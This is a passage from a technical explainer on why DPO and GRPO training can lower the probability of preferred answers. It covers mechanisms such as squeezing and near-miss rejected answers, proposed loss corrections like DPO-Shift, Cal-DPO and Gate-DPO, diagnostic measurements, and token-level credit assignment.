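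During DPO, the probability of the rejected answer fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings and then by rephrasings of the preferred answer. The preferred answer fell slowest, after rising slightly at first in some runs. The margin between the preferred and rejected answers kept growing, so training was succeeding by DPO's own measure, but none of these responses had gained the lost probability.

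Tracking what the paper calls the greedy response shows where the removed probability goes. At each position of the preferred answer, the program feeds the model the preceding tokens of that answer and records the highest probability that any token gets. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. In the comparable SFT run, the log-probability of the preferred answer rose only from −130 to −90, even though training pushed it up directly.

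Each token in this greedy response is the model's most likely next token after the preferred answer's text, not after the earlier greedy tokens, so the model wouldn't generate the response as an answer, and the tokens may not even form a sentence. The rise shows that the model gave much more probability to the most likely token at each position. If the answers had 100 tokens, the typical probability of that token would have gone from about 0.32 to 0.53. The preferred answer's log-probability fell over the same period, so the most likely tokens can't all have been the preferred answer's own.

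The squeezing account also predicts a stronger effect when the model's predictions are already sharply peaked. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, and found that the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster after longer SFT. They link increasingly peaked predictions to repeated phrases in generated text, since the model becomes less likely to choose a word that would end the repetition.

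### Training on the rejected answers first

If the harm comes from pushing down text that is already unlikely, making that text more likely beforehand should reduce the harm. Ren and Sutherland tested this by also training the model to imitate the rejected answers during SFT, then running DPO as usual. The rejected answers then start DPO near a peak of the model's distribution, where pushing them down spreads probability across other answers instead of concentrating it. As expected, the greedy response's log-probability dropped at the start of DPO and ended lower than in the standard procedure, while the other tracked responses fell more slowly.

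GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged the quality of Qwen1.5-1.8B's answers to 1,000 Anthropic-HH test prompts. They compared answers from the modified and standard procedures after equal amounts of DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

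Before DPO, the modified model is slightly worse because it has learned to imitate bad answers. After DPO, it wins every comparison, but by how much depends heavily on the judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, chance alone moves a win rate by one or two percentage points, so the 51.5% win rate is not evidence of a difference.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. The modified SFT stage has twice as many examples and so trains for longer, which could account for part of the result. The researchers also left degenerate answers, such as endless repetitions, out of the win rates. They report that both procedures produced such answers, the modified one less often, but the table doesn't include this difference, which bears most directly on the squeezing effect.

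### From single steps to whole runs

A calculation for one step doesn't determine the result of hundreds of steps, because the favourite token may change, the upward pushes continue, and the coefficients shrink as the margin grows. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether downward pushes steadily steer a model toward the answers it ends up giving.

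They had the finished model answer held-out prompts and called these answers endpoints. At earlier checkpoints, they then computed the inner product of the gradient of the endpoints' log-probabilities and the current training update. A positive score means that the update makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, they could score the upward and downward pushes separately, which tracking probabilities alone doesn't allow. The scores closely matched the actual effect of a single step.

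The clearest support for the idea came from negative preference optimization (NPO), which developers use to make a model forget particular answers. NPO only lowers the probability of those answers and gives no examples of what to produce instead. With Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, its score was positive at every checkpoint over 70 steps. The training consistently moved the models toward the same replacements.

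In DPO, the result depended on the prompts. With Pythia-2.8B and prompts like those in the training data, the upward pushes accounted for most of the movement toward the endpoints, and the downward pushes showed no clear tendency to move toward them. With prompts from a different dataset on similar tasks, the upward pushes led toward the endpoints early in training and the downward pushes led away from them, but later these directions reversed. In Qwen3-1.7B, the downward pushes similarly switched to leading toward the endpoints late in training.

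A push away from the endpoints isn't necessarily harmful. Wang and colleagues found that the win rate fell when they removed the downward pushes early in DPO, and also when they removed the upward pushes late, although each had been moving the model away from its final answers at that stage. They interpret this as regularization, in which one push keeps the other from going too far.

These findings limit how much the one-step calculation can explain, but they don't refute it. Endpoints are complete answers from the end of training, while the squeezing effect concerns the most likely token at a given step. If early steps concentrate probability on one token and later steps move it elsewhere, squeezing has occurred but the endpoints won't show it. The scores also assume plain gradient steps, whereas Adam would rescale each weight's share.

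In a follow-up experiment, the researchers changed DPO to shift weight gradually from the upward push to the downward push, which raised the AlpacaEval win rate for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B. We would expect mostly downward pushes late in training to do damage if we considered only the squeezing effect. The result is evidence against treating every strong downward push as a mistake, although part of the gain may come from the schedule's extra settings, which the researchers tuned on held-out data.

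### Learning from wrong answers only

Policy-gradient methods push down answers that the model has just generated, so they push down likely answers more often than unlikely ones. In the four-token example, the model samples A seventy times as often as D, so most updates spread probability out. If every sampled token got the same downward coefficient, the spreading and squeezing would cancel exactly on average, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient.

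Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, isolated the downward pushes by training a model only to lower the probability of its incorrect answers. They sampled eight answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset. For comparison, they trained other copies on only the correct answers or on both kinds. They report Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures accuracy on a single attempt, and Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution in 256 attempts.

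| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME 2025 Pass@1 | AIME 2025 Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on wrong answers alone improved accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and kept the full range of solutions, while training on correct answers alone lowered Pass@256 by almost six points. The AIME results at Pass@256 are weaker evidence than they look, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gap between 50.0 and 53.3 is a single problem.

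The model's entropy on test problems dropped quickly when training used only correct answers, but stayed close to its starting level when training used only wrong ones. The second result is the opposite of squeezing, and the last column of the four-token table shows how it can happen. A wrong token is often one to which the model gave a high probability, and lowering that probability raises the probabilities of the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues add that a token with a probability near 1 has an error signal near zero, so training on a wrong answer barely changes the model's ordinary grammar and phrasing.

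Rewarding correct answers with +1 and wrong answers with 0 gives the same expected gradient as rewarding them with 0 and −1, because the two schemes differ only by a baseline of 1. Their different outcomes must therefore come from something other than the average gradient, such as the small number of samples, several updates per batch, or Adam.

Suppose a model has two correct answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 0.5, and no wrong ones. Training on wrong answers makes no update. Training on correct answers raises the probability of whichever one is sampled. With a step size of 1 on the logits, one update raises that answer's probability to 0.73, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. The average update is zero, but chance can still move nearly all the probability to one of the two answers.

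Training on wrong answers can only promote outputs that are already plausible under the model. The researchers describe it as refining existing knowledge, and they recommend their weighted version for models with a strong starting point, such as the Qwen family. Training on wrong answers raised Qwen3-4B's Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 in non-thinking mode, but the model already had this ability, since it reaches 94.5 in thinking mode.

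Wang and colleagues' probing results agree with this on one point. In PPO with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and in GRPO with Gemma4-E4B on function calling, the upward pushes led toward the final answers and the downward pushes consistently led away from them. The researchers read this as a sign that downward pushes keep the model exploring. For PPO, the combined effect was slightly negative. Taken literally, that would mean the policy updates made the model's final answers less likely over the run, so something in training that this score leaves out probably matters too.

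### Wrong answers that are nearly right

Sampling answers from the model doesn't fully protect the correct ones from losing probability. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single GRPO update changes the log-probability of correct answers. They used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and mathematics questions for which the eight sampled answers included both correct and incorrect ones. For each question, they updated the model once from its original weights and averaged the change over the correct answers.

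The correct answers to some questions barely gained probability, and the correct answers to others lost it. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they repeated the update with all the negative advantages set to zero, which removed the downward pushes, the correct answers to many of these questions gained several times as much, so the downward pushes were responsible. But on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correct answers to some other questions gained less without the downward pushes than with them.

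The worst-affected questions had wrong answers that were almost right. One question was how many numbers are both a prime below 30 and a positive odd number. The incorrect answer has the correct primes and sound reasoning about the overlap, but it leaves 29 out of the final list and counts eight numbers instead of nine. GRPO applies the negative advantage to the sound steps as well, even though a correct answer would also contain them. In other cases, the answer was right and only the format was wrong.

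Unlike squeezing, this harm depends on how much the wrong answer has in common with the correct ones. Deng and colleagues built a score from the similarity of hidden states and prediction errors. It picked out five or six of the ten worst-affected questions, where a random ranking would find about two. They use a related score to reduce the push on individual tokens. A theorem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) covers both effects for models that call search tools. It shows that the damage to correct answers grows when the wrong ones are improbable under the model, and when their hidden states resemble those of the correct ones.

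However, removing the downward pushes entirely did not improve the results. After full training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score over five mathematics benchmarks was 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% with upward pushes only, compared with 19.1% before training. The difference between the two methods is small, and half of it comes from one additional AIME problem, so it suggests little more than that the downward pushes did no net harm.

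Nearly correct answers may also be the most instructive. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. Cai and colleagues' DPO experiments suggest the opposite, because rejected answers from a smaller model worked better than the trained model's own mistakes. Both findings could hold if near misses contain the most useful information but training uniformly against the whole answer wastes it, since most of the steps were fine. Neither study tests that explanation directly.

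### When pushing down helps, and what to measure

Pushing down an answer's probability is most likely to help when the model often produces that answer, its other likely answers include good ones, and the push stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. It is riskier when the rejected answer comes from another source and the model already gives it a low probability, when the model's most likely answer is itself poor, or when the rejected answer shares most of its steps with a good one. A higher learning rate strengthens every part of the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland note that the low learning rates usually used for DPO unintentionally limit the damage.

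The loss and the margin can't distinguish these cases, but a few other measurements can. The most direct is the probability of the greedy tokens on a fixed set of prompts, including some from outside the training data. Developers can compute it along the preferred answers, as Ren and Sutherland did, with almost no extra computation. They should also have the model generate complete greedy answers at several checkpoints, track the log-probability of each answer, and read the answers. If the preferred answer's probability falls while the greedy answer's rises, the quality of the greedy answer determines whether the shift is a problem. If the greedy answer is a sound paraphrase of the preferred one, the shift is harmless.

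Entropy measures how concentrated the predictions have become across all tokens, including those that no probe response covers. A drop in entropy doesn't prove damage. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, PPO and GRPO both lowered entropy considerably while accuracy rose, and the damage appeared only in Pass@k for large k. For tasks with checkable answers, it makes sense to track entropy together with accuracy over one attempt and over many.

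Researchers should measure repetition separately. A program can record the share of generated answers that keep repeating the same sequence of, say, four words, or that reach the length limit without finishing. Researchers have to use the same sampling settings for every checkpoint, because lowering the temperature, which favours likely tokens, also produces more repetition. They should also keep degenerate answers in the quality comparison and count them as losses.

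These measurements alone don't show that the downward push caused the change. To test this, developers can copy a checkpoint, set the negative coefficients to zero in one copy, as Deng and colleagues did, and train both copies on the same batches. If the greedy answer's probability rises and entropy falls only in the copy with downward pushes, squeezing is the likely cause. If both copies change in the same way, the upward pushes are enough to explain the change.

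## Choosing a correction when the preferred answer loses probability

If training has made the preferred answer less likely, developers can leave the run alone, change the loss or replace some of the answers. A correction usually has a drawback, often a smaller gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so developers should first check whether the fall has done any harm.

### When the fall does no harm

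The preferred answer's log-probability covers only its exact wording, and other wordings may be just as good. Suppose a model should refuse a dangerous request. Before training, it assigns a probability of 0.20 to the refusal stored in the dataset, 0.60 to refusals in other words and 0.20 to harmful answers. After training, the stored refusal has fallen to 0.05. If the other refusals have risen to 0.93, the model now refuses 98% of the time, up from 80%. If they have fallen to 0.35, it gives a harmful answer 60% of the time. The stored refusal's log-probability is the same in both cases, so developers have to sample answers and count the refusals to tell them apart.

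We should also expect some fall when developers apply SFT to the preferred answers before DPO, as *From r to Q* (2024) argues. If SFT has worked perfectly, the model generates each preferred answer exactly as often as it occurs in the data, and any other probabilities would give those answers a lower average log-probability. For example, if two answers make up 60% and 40% of the preferred answers to a prompt, the SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If DPO moves these to 0.7 and 0.3, the average log-probability falls by about 0.02. The fall equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a version of this argument which concludes that DPO inevitably makes the preferred answer less likely.

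The measurements in *From r to Q* fit the argument. When SFT came first, the preferred and rejected answers both lost probability relative to the reference model, while the gap between them grew. Without SFT, the probabilities showed no clear trend, and those of the preferred answers stayed above their reference values.

But "inevitably" is too strong for ordinary training runs, because SFT rarely reproduces the preferred answers perfectly and developers often use different data for the two stages. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) started every run from an SFT model. DPO lowered the average log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 in Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, but raised it by 1.1 in LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback. The KL argument also doesn't show which answers gain probability. *From r to Q* warns that the probability goes to answers extrapolated from the data, which could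 cause overfitting.

A large fall in the preferred answer's probability can leave a model's general quality intact. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with a correction that slightly weakens the push on the rejected answer. On held-out preferred answers, a typical token had a probability of about 0.05 after DPO and 0.22 with the correction. The correction did not improve the models' own answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4o graded. It scored 6.44 against DPO's 6.51 with Llama 3-8B, and both scored 6.88 with Qwen 2-7B.

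### When the preferred answer is the target

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is more worrying when few other answers are acceptable. Suppose a model solves a hard maths problem in 2% of attempts, and the preferred answer is a correct proof from a stronger model. If the proof and the rejected attempt both lose probability, most of the answers that could gain that probability are wrong. The same concern applies to function calls that need exact arguments, and to refusals when the model's main alternative is to comply.

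Developers can decide whether to apply a correction by sampling answers before and after training and comparing the share that is acceptable. This takes many samples if the model rarely succeeds, so they can also track the log-probabilities of several different correct proofs. If only the preferred proof in the training data becomes less likely, the model may have moved to another valid solution. If all of the correct proofs become less likely while wrong answers become more likely, a correction is worth making.

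### How the balance of the pushes determines the result

Most corrections change the balance between the upward and downward pushes. For a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

change for y+ = learning rate × (a × N+ − b × I)

change for y− = learning rate × (a × I − b × N−),

where a is the coefficient on the preferred answer and b is the size of the negative coefficient on the rejected one. N+ and N− are the squared lengths of the two answers' gradients, and I is the gradient inner product. In DPO, a and b are equal, so the preferred answer falls whenever I is larger than N+.

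The table shows a pair with N+ = 4, N− = 9 and I = 5, leaving out the learning rate.

| Upward push a | Downward push b | Change for y+ | Change for y− | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1 | 0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

When training pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with equal strength, both lose probability. Halving the downward push keeps the preferred answer from losing probability, but it also causes the rejected answer to gain probability. If the rejected answer is a set of dangerous instructions, this may be worse than no correction.

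Doubling the upward push has the same effect as halving the downward one, except that every change is twice as large. Adam removes much of this difference in size, so the two corrections can produce nearly the same step.

For this pair, the preferred answer gains probability if b/a is below 4/5, and the rejected answer loses probability if b/a is above 5/9. Any ratio between 0.56 and 0.80 therefore moves both answers in the intended direction. Such a range exists for every pair with a positive inner product unless the two gradients are parallel, but the range differs from pair to pair, so a single setting for the whole dataset will be too weak for some pairs and too strong for others.

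### Adding push to the preferred answer

The simplest way to strengthen the upward push is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(m) − λ × log p(y+).

The coefficient on the preferred answer becomes beta × σ(−m) + λ, and the one on the rejected answer stays at −beta × σ(−m). With beta at 0.1 and λ at 0.01, the coefficients start at +0.060 and −0.050. When the log-ratio difference reaches 50, they are about +0.011 and −0.001, so training on that pair has turned into SFT. The λ term protects the preferred answer late in training, but it also keeps teaching the model to copy the stored text, including its style and any mistakes.

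Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, propose adding an SFT term and weighting the two gradients separately. They first reproduced the problem in a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers. The preferred answers gained probability early in training and later lost it, while answers that appeared in no pair gained. In tests on language models, they report that these changes improved stability and performance, but that strong regularization moves training away from learning preferences.

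They explain the fall by showing that the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But the gradient with respect to the weights stays bounded, because the small probability cancels the large slope and leaves DPO's usual coefficient, which never exceeds beta. An unlikely answer can still dominate an update, because unlikely tokens have larger error signals and so tend to make N− large.

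Pal and colleagues designed DPO-Positive (2024) to stop the preferred answer's likelihood from falling. A simple penalty of this kind adds λ × max(0, −Δ(y+)) to the loss. The preferred answer gets an extra push of λ while its log-probability is below the reference value, and none once it recovers. Unlike a permanent SFT term, this doesn't make the model imitate an answer that is already more likely than it was under the reference model. However, the reference value is an arbitrary floor, so if the reference model gives a correct proof a very low probability, the penalty only keeps it from falling further. The extra push can also raise the rejected answer, as in the last row of the table.

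Cal-DPO gives each answer its own target. In the form that Mouiche and Bahi use, it adds

(Δ(y+) − c)² + (Δ(y−) + c)²

to the DPO loss, with c = 1/(2 × beta). With beta at 0.1, the preferred answer's target is a rise of 5 and the rejected answer's target is a fall of 5. The coefficients start at +10.05 and −10.05, so the first step has the same balance as DPO and can lower the preferred answer in the same way. But if the preferred answer has fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 4, the coefficients are about +14 and −2. The upward push grows as the preferred answer moves away from its target, and the downward push fades as the rejected answer approaches its own.

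### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's change in log-probability by a factor f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(beta × (Δ(y+) − f × Δ(y−))).

If s is the sigmoid factor for this modified margin, the coefficients are +beta × s and −f × beta × s. Their relative size, f, is the same for every pair at a given point in training but can rise or fall during the run.

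Yang and colleagues prove two differences between a DPO-Shift step and a DPO step from the same weights. DPO-Shift changes the preferred answer's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) × I. The extra change in a smoothed measure of how often the model orders pairs correctly is proportional to (1 − f) × (I − N−). In the worked example, setting f to 0.5 adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the change in the preferred answer's log-probability and 0.5 × (5 − 9) = −2 to the change in the gap, which matches the table.

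To see how often this trade-off occurs, the researchers computed both quantities for UltraFeedback test pairs, using a Llama 3-8B model after SFT. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the effect on the ordering was negative for 81.7%. For the 28.6% without a positive inner product, weakening the downward push would not help the preferred answer and would usually make it gain less. A factor above 1 might suit those pairs, but applying 1.05 to the whole dataset soon made the model produce unreadable text.

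When Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B were trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch, smaller values of f made the preferred answers more probable but reduced the share of test pairs that the models ordered correctly. The table gives MT-Bench scores for some settings.

| f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |
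| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Halving the downward push clearly hurt both models. Of the 16 settings, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen, but no fixed value beat DPO with both models. The best of 16 scores will also look better than it is, because it is the best partly by chance. The researchers also report wins over DPO in a separate comparison, but the judge there saw the dataset's reference answer and considered closeness to it, which favours a method that keeps the model near the preferred text.

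Bounded DPO, from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), limits how much lowering the rejected answer's probability can improve the loss. It replaces that probability with a mixture of the answer's current and reference probabilities. With equal weights, the rejected answer's term becomes log(0.5 × p(y−)/p_ref(y−) + 0.5). This term can't go below log 0.5, or about −0.69, however unlikely the answer becomes, so any further improvement has to come from the preferred answer.

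Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the rejected one. Training might lower them to 0.2 and 0.01, or change them to 0.8 and 0.04. The log-ratio difference is 1.61 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same. With the mixture, the difference is −0.10 in the first case and 1.05 in the second, so the bounded loss is slightly higher in the first case than it was before training. The mixture also multiplies the downward coefficient by ratio/(ratio + 1), which is 0.5 at the start and under 0.01 once the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 5. In a long answer, tiny decreases per token can add up to 5, so the downward push may end early.

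### Reducing the push only on unlikely answers

Gradient-Gated DPO, or Gate-DPO, weakens the downward push separately for each pair, depending on how likely the rejected answer currently is. Mouiche and Bahi use the loss

−log σ(beta × (Δ(y+) − g × Δ(y−))), with g = σ(50 × (s − τ)).

In the sequence-level version, s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens, and the threshold τ is 0.10. When s is 0.20, g is 0.99, so the pair gets almost the ordinary DPO update. When s is 0.10, g is 0.50, and when s is 0.05, g is 0.08. A token-level version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and τ to 0.005. Its g can't fall below 0.44, so it never removes more than 56% of the rejected answer's weight. The program treats the gate g as a constant when it computes the gradient, so training can't lower the loss by changing g.

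The coefficients are +c for the preferred answer and −g × c for the rejected one, where c is beta times the sigmoid factor for the gated margin. Since the gate makes this margin smaller, c shrinks more slowly than in DPO. If beta is 0.1, the preferred answer hasn't changed and the rejected answer has fallen by 40, DPO's upward and downward pushes are each 0.0018. With g at 0.5, they are 0.012 upward and 0.006 downward. The downward push is stronger than DPO's, but the preferred answer still benefits because the upward push has grown more. Only a much smaller g would also make the downward push weaker than DPO's.

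Unlike DPO-Shift, Gate-DPO doesn't treat all pairs the same, but it doesn't measure the gradient inner product. The gate leaves the push on a likely rejected answer almost unchanged, even if that answer shares most of its gradient with the preferred one. An unlikely rejected answer may have a small inner product with the preferred answer, which then needs no protection. Gating can also overcorrect, as in the third row of the worked example. In LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH, the rejected answers' log-probability fell by 0.88 with DPO but rose by 0.08 with the token-level gate. When the model had also trained on the rejected answers during SFT, it rose by 0.15 without the gate and 2.17 with it. Mouiche and Bahi attribute such rises to the push on the preferred answer, which also raises the rejected answer through the inner product.

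The gate adds less than 5% to training time, but developers have to choose its threshold. In a Pythia-410M model that had first trained on rejected answers, the sequence-level gate hardly acted at a threshold of 0.03, and the preferred answers still fell by 5.4.

### Comparing corrections on one model

Mouiche and Bahi also compared several corrections on Pythia-410M, training on about 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs for five epochs. The numbers are average changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

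| Method | Preferred answers | Gap to rejected answers | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| SFT on rejected answers, then DPO | −12.20 | +8.86 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | +14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | +1.17 | +8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | +1.30 | +8.90 | −3.86 |

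The four methods at the bottom of the table nearly or fully prevent the fall in the preferred answer's probability, but their gap is about 40% smaller than DPO's. IPO and Cal-DPO have fixed targets, so much of the benefit may come from stopping the downward push in time, regardless of the rule used to stop it. DPO-Shift barely helps here, although Yang and colleagues found a large effect on bigger models. The result may depend on the schedule for f, the model, and the data.

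The differences among the best methods are too small to rank them. In a separate test of the gate's threshold, with the same model and training budget, the DPO baseline lowered the preferred answers by only 4.84, and the sequence-level gate raised them by 3.50. Both numbers differ from those in the table by more than Cal-DPO and Gate-DPO differ from each other. The last column is also hard to interpret, because the unrelated text includes shuffled words, to which a good model should assign low probability.

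Evidence about answer quality is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers from gated and ungated models on 30 prompts and favoured the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. The comparisons reuse the same prompts, so they are not independent. The judges also chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference, and Mouiche and Bahi note that this didn't always favour fluent text. Answers from both DPO and Gate-DPO often became repetitive.

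The table doesn't include an SFT term, DPO-Positive or Bounded DPO, and Yang and colleagues compared DPO-Shift only with DPO. These results therefore can't show which correction is best for a model with 7 billion parameters or more, or whether any correction protects correct proofs or refusals.

### Changing which answers training pushes

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and replace the answers. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a theorem on when an answer gains probability. It compares how often the answer wins its comparisons with how often the current model implies that it should win, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The answer gains if its true win rate is higher than the implied one, and loses if it is lower. The change is proportional to

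(true win rate − implied win rate) × how often the answer appears × its squared gradient.

At the start of DPO, the model's implied win rate is 50% for every comparison. An answer that truly wins 70% of its comparisons therefore gains probability until its implied rate reaches 70%, and loses probability if the rate goes higher. An answer that never appears in the data gets no update, which is a reason to include good answers often enough for training to act on them.

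Taken literally, the theorem rules out likelihood displacement for an answer that appears in only one comparison and wins it. The answer's recorded win rate is 100%, and its implied win rate is always lower, so its probability should always rise. This follows because the proof includes only the answer's own gradient in the update, which amounts to setting that gradient's inner product with every other answer's gradient to zero. In the worked example, the changes would then be +4 and −9 instead of −1 and −4.

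Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities between answers, an explanation they tested on 64 prompts. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A lightly edited copy of the preferred answer also became more likely, while the probability of an independently written answer hardly changed. After one step on all the pairs together, many preferred answers became less likely. The interference in this experiment came from other pairs, so rebalancing the upward and downward pushes within each pair might not remove it. Developers can repeat this test on their own data by training one copy of a checkpoint on a single pair and another on the full batch.

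In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The model generated 16 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best answer from a pool of these 16 and the original preferred answer. That became the new preferred answer. The rejected answers stayed the same, so the experiment did not test fully on-policy pairs. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the trained model.

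| Training data | Win rate against original data | GSM8K (maths) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | – | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| One refresh | 52.7% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Two refreshes | 58.6% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

Fresh answers also helped more than extra training alone: after two rounds, the refreshed model won 54.1% of comparisons with a model trained for two rounds on the original pairs. But the win rates come from the same reward model that chose the training answers. The researchers see no consistent sign that the model exploited flaws in that reward model, yet the 7.6-point drop on IFEval in the second round is a reason for caution. The researchers also don't report whether the preferred answers became more likely.

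Replacing the rejected answers with new samples from the current model should address displacement more directly. Yan and colleagues argue that these on-policy answers start with a higher probability, so it takes longer for that probability to become negligible. But developers have to keep generating and scoring new answers, and the new pairs can still have large inner products.

### Matching the correction to the symptom

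To use the table, developers need to have sampled answers as well as tracked log-probabilities. Before training, they can also filter out pairs whose two answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues measure this with the CHES score, which compares the hidden states that the model computes for the two answers.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction to try | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred answer falls, but sampled answers stay good | Other good answers have gained | None | Share of acceptable answers |
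| The preferred answer falls even when training uses only its own pair | Large inner product between the two answers | Slightly weaker downward push, or filtering | Whether the rejected answer rises |
| The preferred answer rises with its own pair but falls with the full batch | Interference from other pairs | Small SFT term or one-sided penalty | Copying of stored text, quality on new prompts |
| The rejected answer is already very unlikely, and the greedy answer keeps gaining | Continued push on unlikely text | Gate-DPO, a loss with a target, or fresh rejected answers | Repetition, and how often the gate acts |
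| Both answers rise after a correction | Downward push now too weak | Stronger downward push | How often the model gives the rejected kind of answer |
| The model rarely generates anything like the stored answers | Off-policy data | Fresh pairs | Tests that don't use the same reward model |

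## Dividing credit among the tokens of an answer

DPO and GRPO give every token of an answer the same coefficient because a preference or score applies to the whole answer. Often, though, a single step determines whether the answer is good. Pushing down less on a rejected answer protects its correct parts but also weakens the correction of its mistake. Credit assignment methods in reinforcement learning try to estimate how much each token or step contributed to the score, so that training can push hardest on those that contributed most.

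### A solution with one wrong step

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and 4 boxes of 15 pens, gives away 10 pens and sells the rest for $2 each. A model works out the income as follows:

1. 3 × 12 = 36
2. 4 × 15 = 50
3. 36 + 50 = 86
4. 86 − 10 = 76
5. 76 × 2 = 152

The correct result is $172. Only step 2 contains an error, since steps 3 to 5 calculate correctly from its result. If correct solutions score 1, wrong ones score 0 and the model solves this problem half the time, the baseline is 0.5 and every token here gets a coefficient of −0.5. Training therefore applies the same negative coefficient to the correct "36" after "3 × 12 =" as to the incorrect "50" after "4 × 15 =".

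DPO does much the same if this solution is the rejected answer. When the preferred solution begins with exactly the same first step, the upward and downward pushes on that step's probability cancel. DPO still pushes down the probability of steps 3 to 5, because the preferred solution continues from 60 instead of 50.

In policy-gradient training, new samples gradually correct the problem. Step 1 also occurs in correct solutions, where its coefficient is +0.5, so its upward and downward pushes cancel on average. The pushes on "50" and "60" add up instead, because "50" occurs almost only in wrong solutions and "60" mostly in correct ones. With fresh samples, the expected gradient is the same as it would be with perfectly divided credit.

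The step "36 + 50 = 86" comes after the error and occurs only in wrong solutions. If the model wrote many different continuations after the same mistake, each would get a coefficient of −0.5, and because the coefficients are equal, their effects would cancel on average, as a baseline's does. But the model seldom makes the same mistake after exactly the same words twice, so training usually lowers the probability of a single continuation. Correct additions in other solutions then have to offset that decrease through the shared weights. DPO on stored pairs doesn't average over different continuations at all, because every epoch repeats the same rejected answer.

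### Why the averaging is slow

A shared coefficient adds noise at positions that don't affect the score. Suppose the model gives "60" and "50" a probability of 0.5 each, and this choice alone decides the score. At 300 other positions, it chooses between two equally good words, also with probabilities of 0.5. Each sampled answer raises the logit of "60" by 0.25, whichever number the model picked. At each of the other positions, the same answer raises or lowers the first word's logit by 0.25 at random.

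Averaged over n answers, the push on "60" stays at 0.25, while each random push shrinks to about 0.25/√n. The 300 random pushes have a combined length of about 0.25 × √(300/n). With 8 answers that is 1.5, or six times the useful push, and it takes about 300 answers for the two to be equal. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the related argument in *S2T-RLHF* that when one score at the end of a long answer drives the updates for all its tokens, most of the tokens' coefficients have the same sign, and the gradient tends to grow with the number of tokens.

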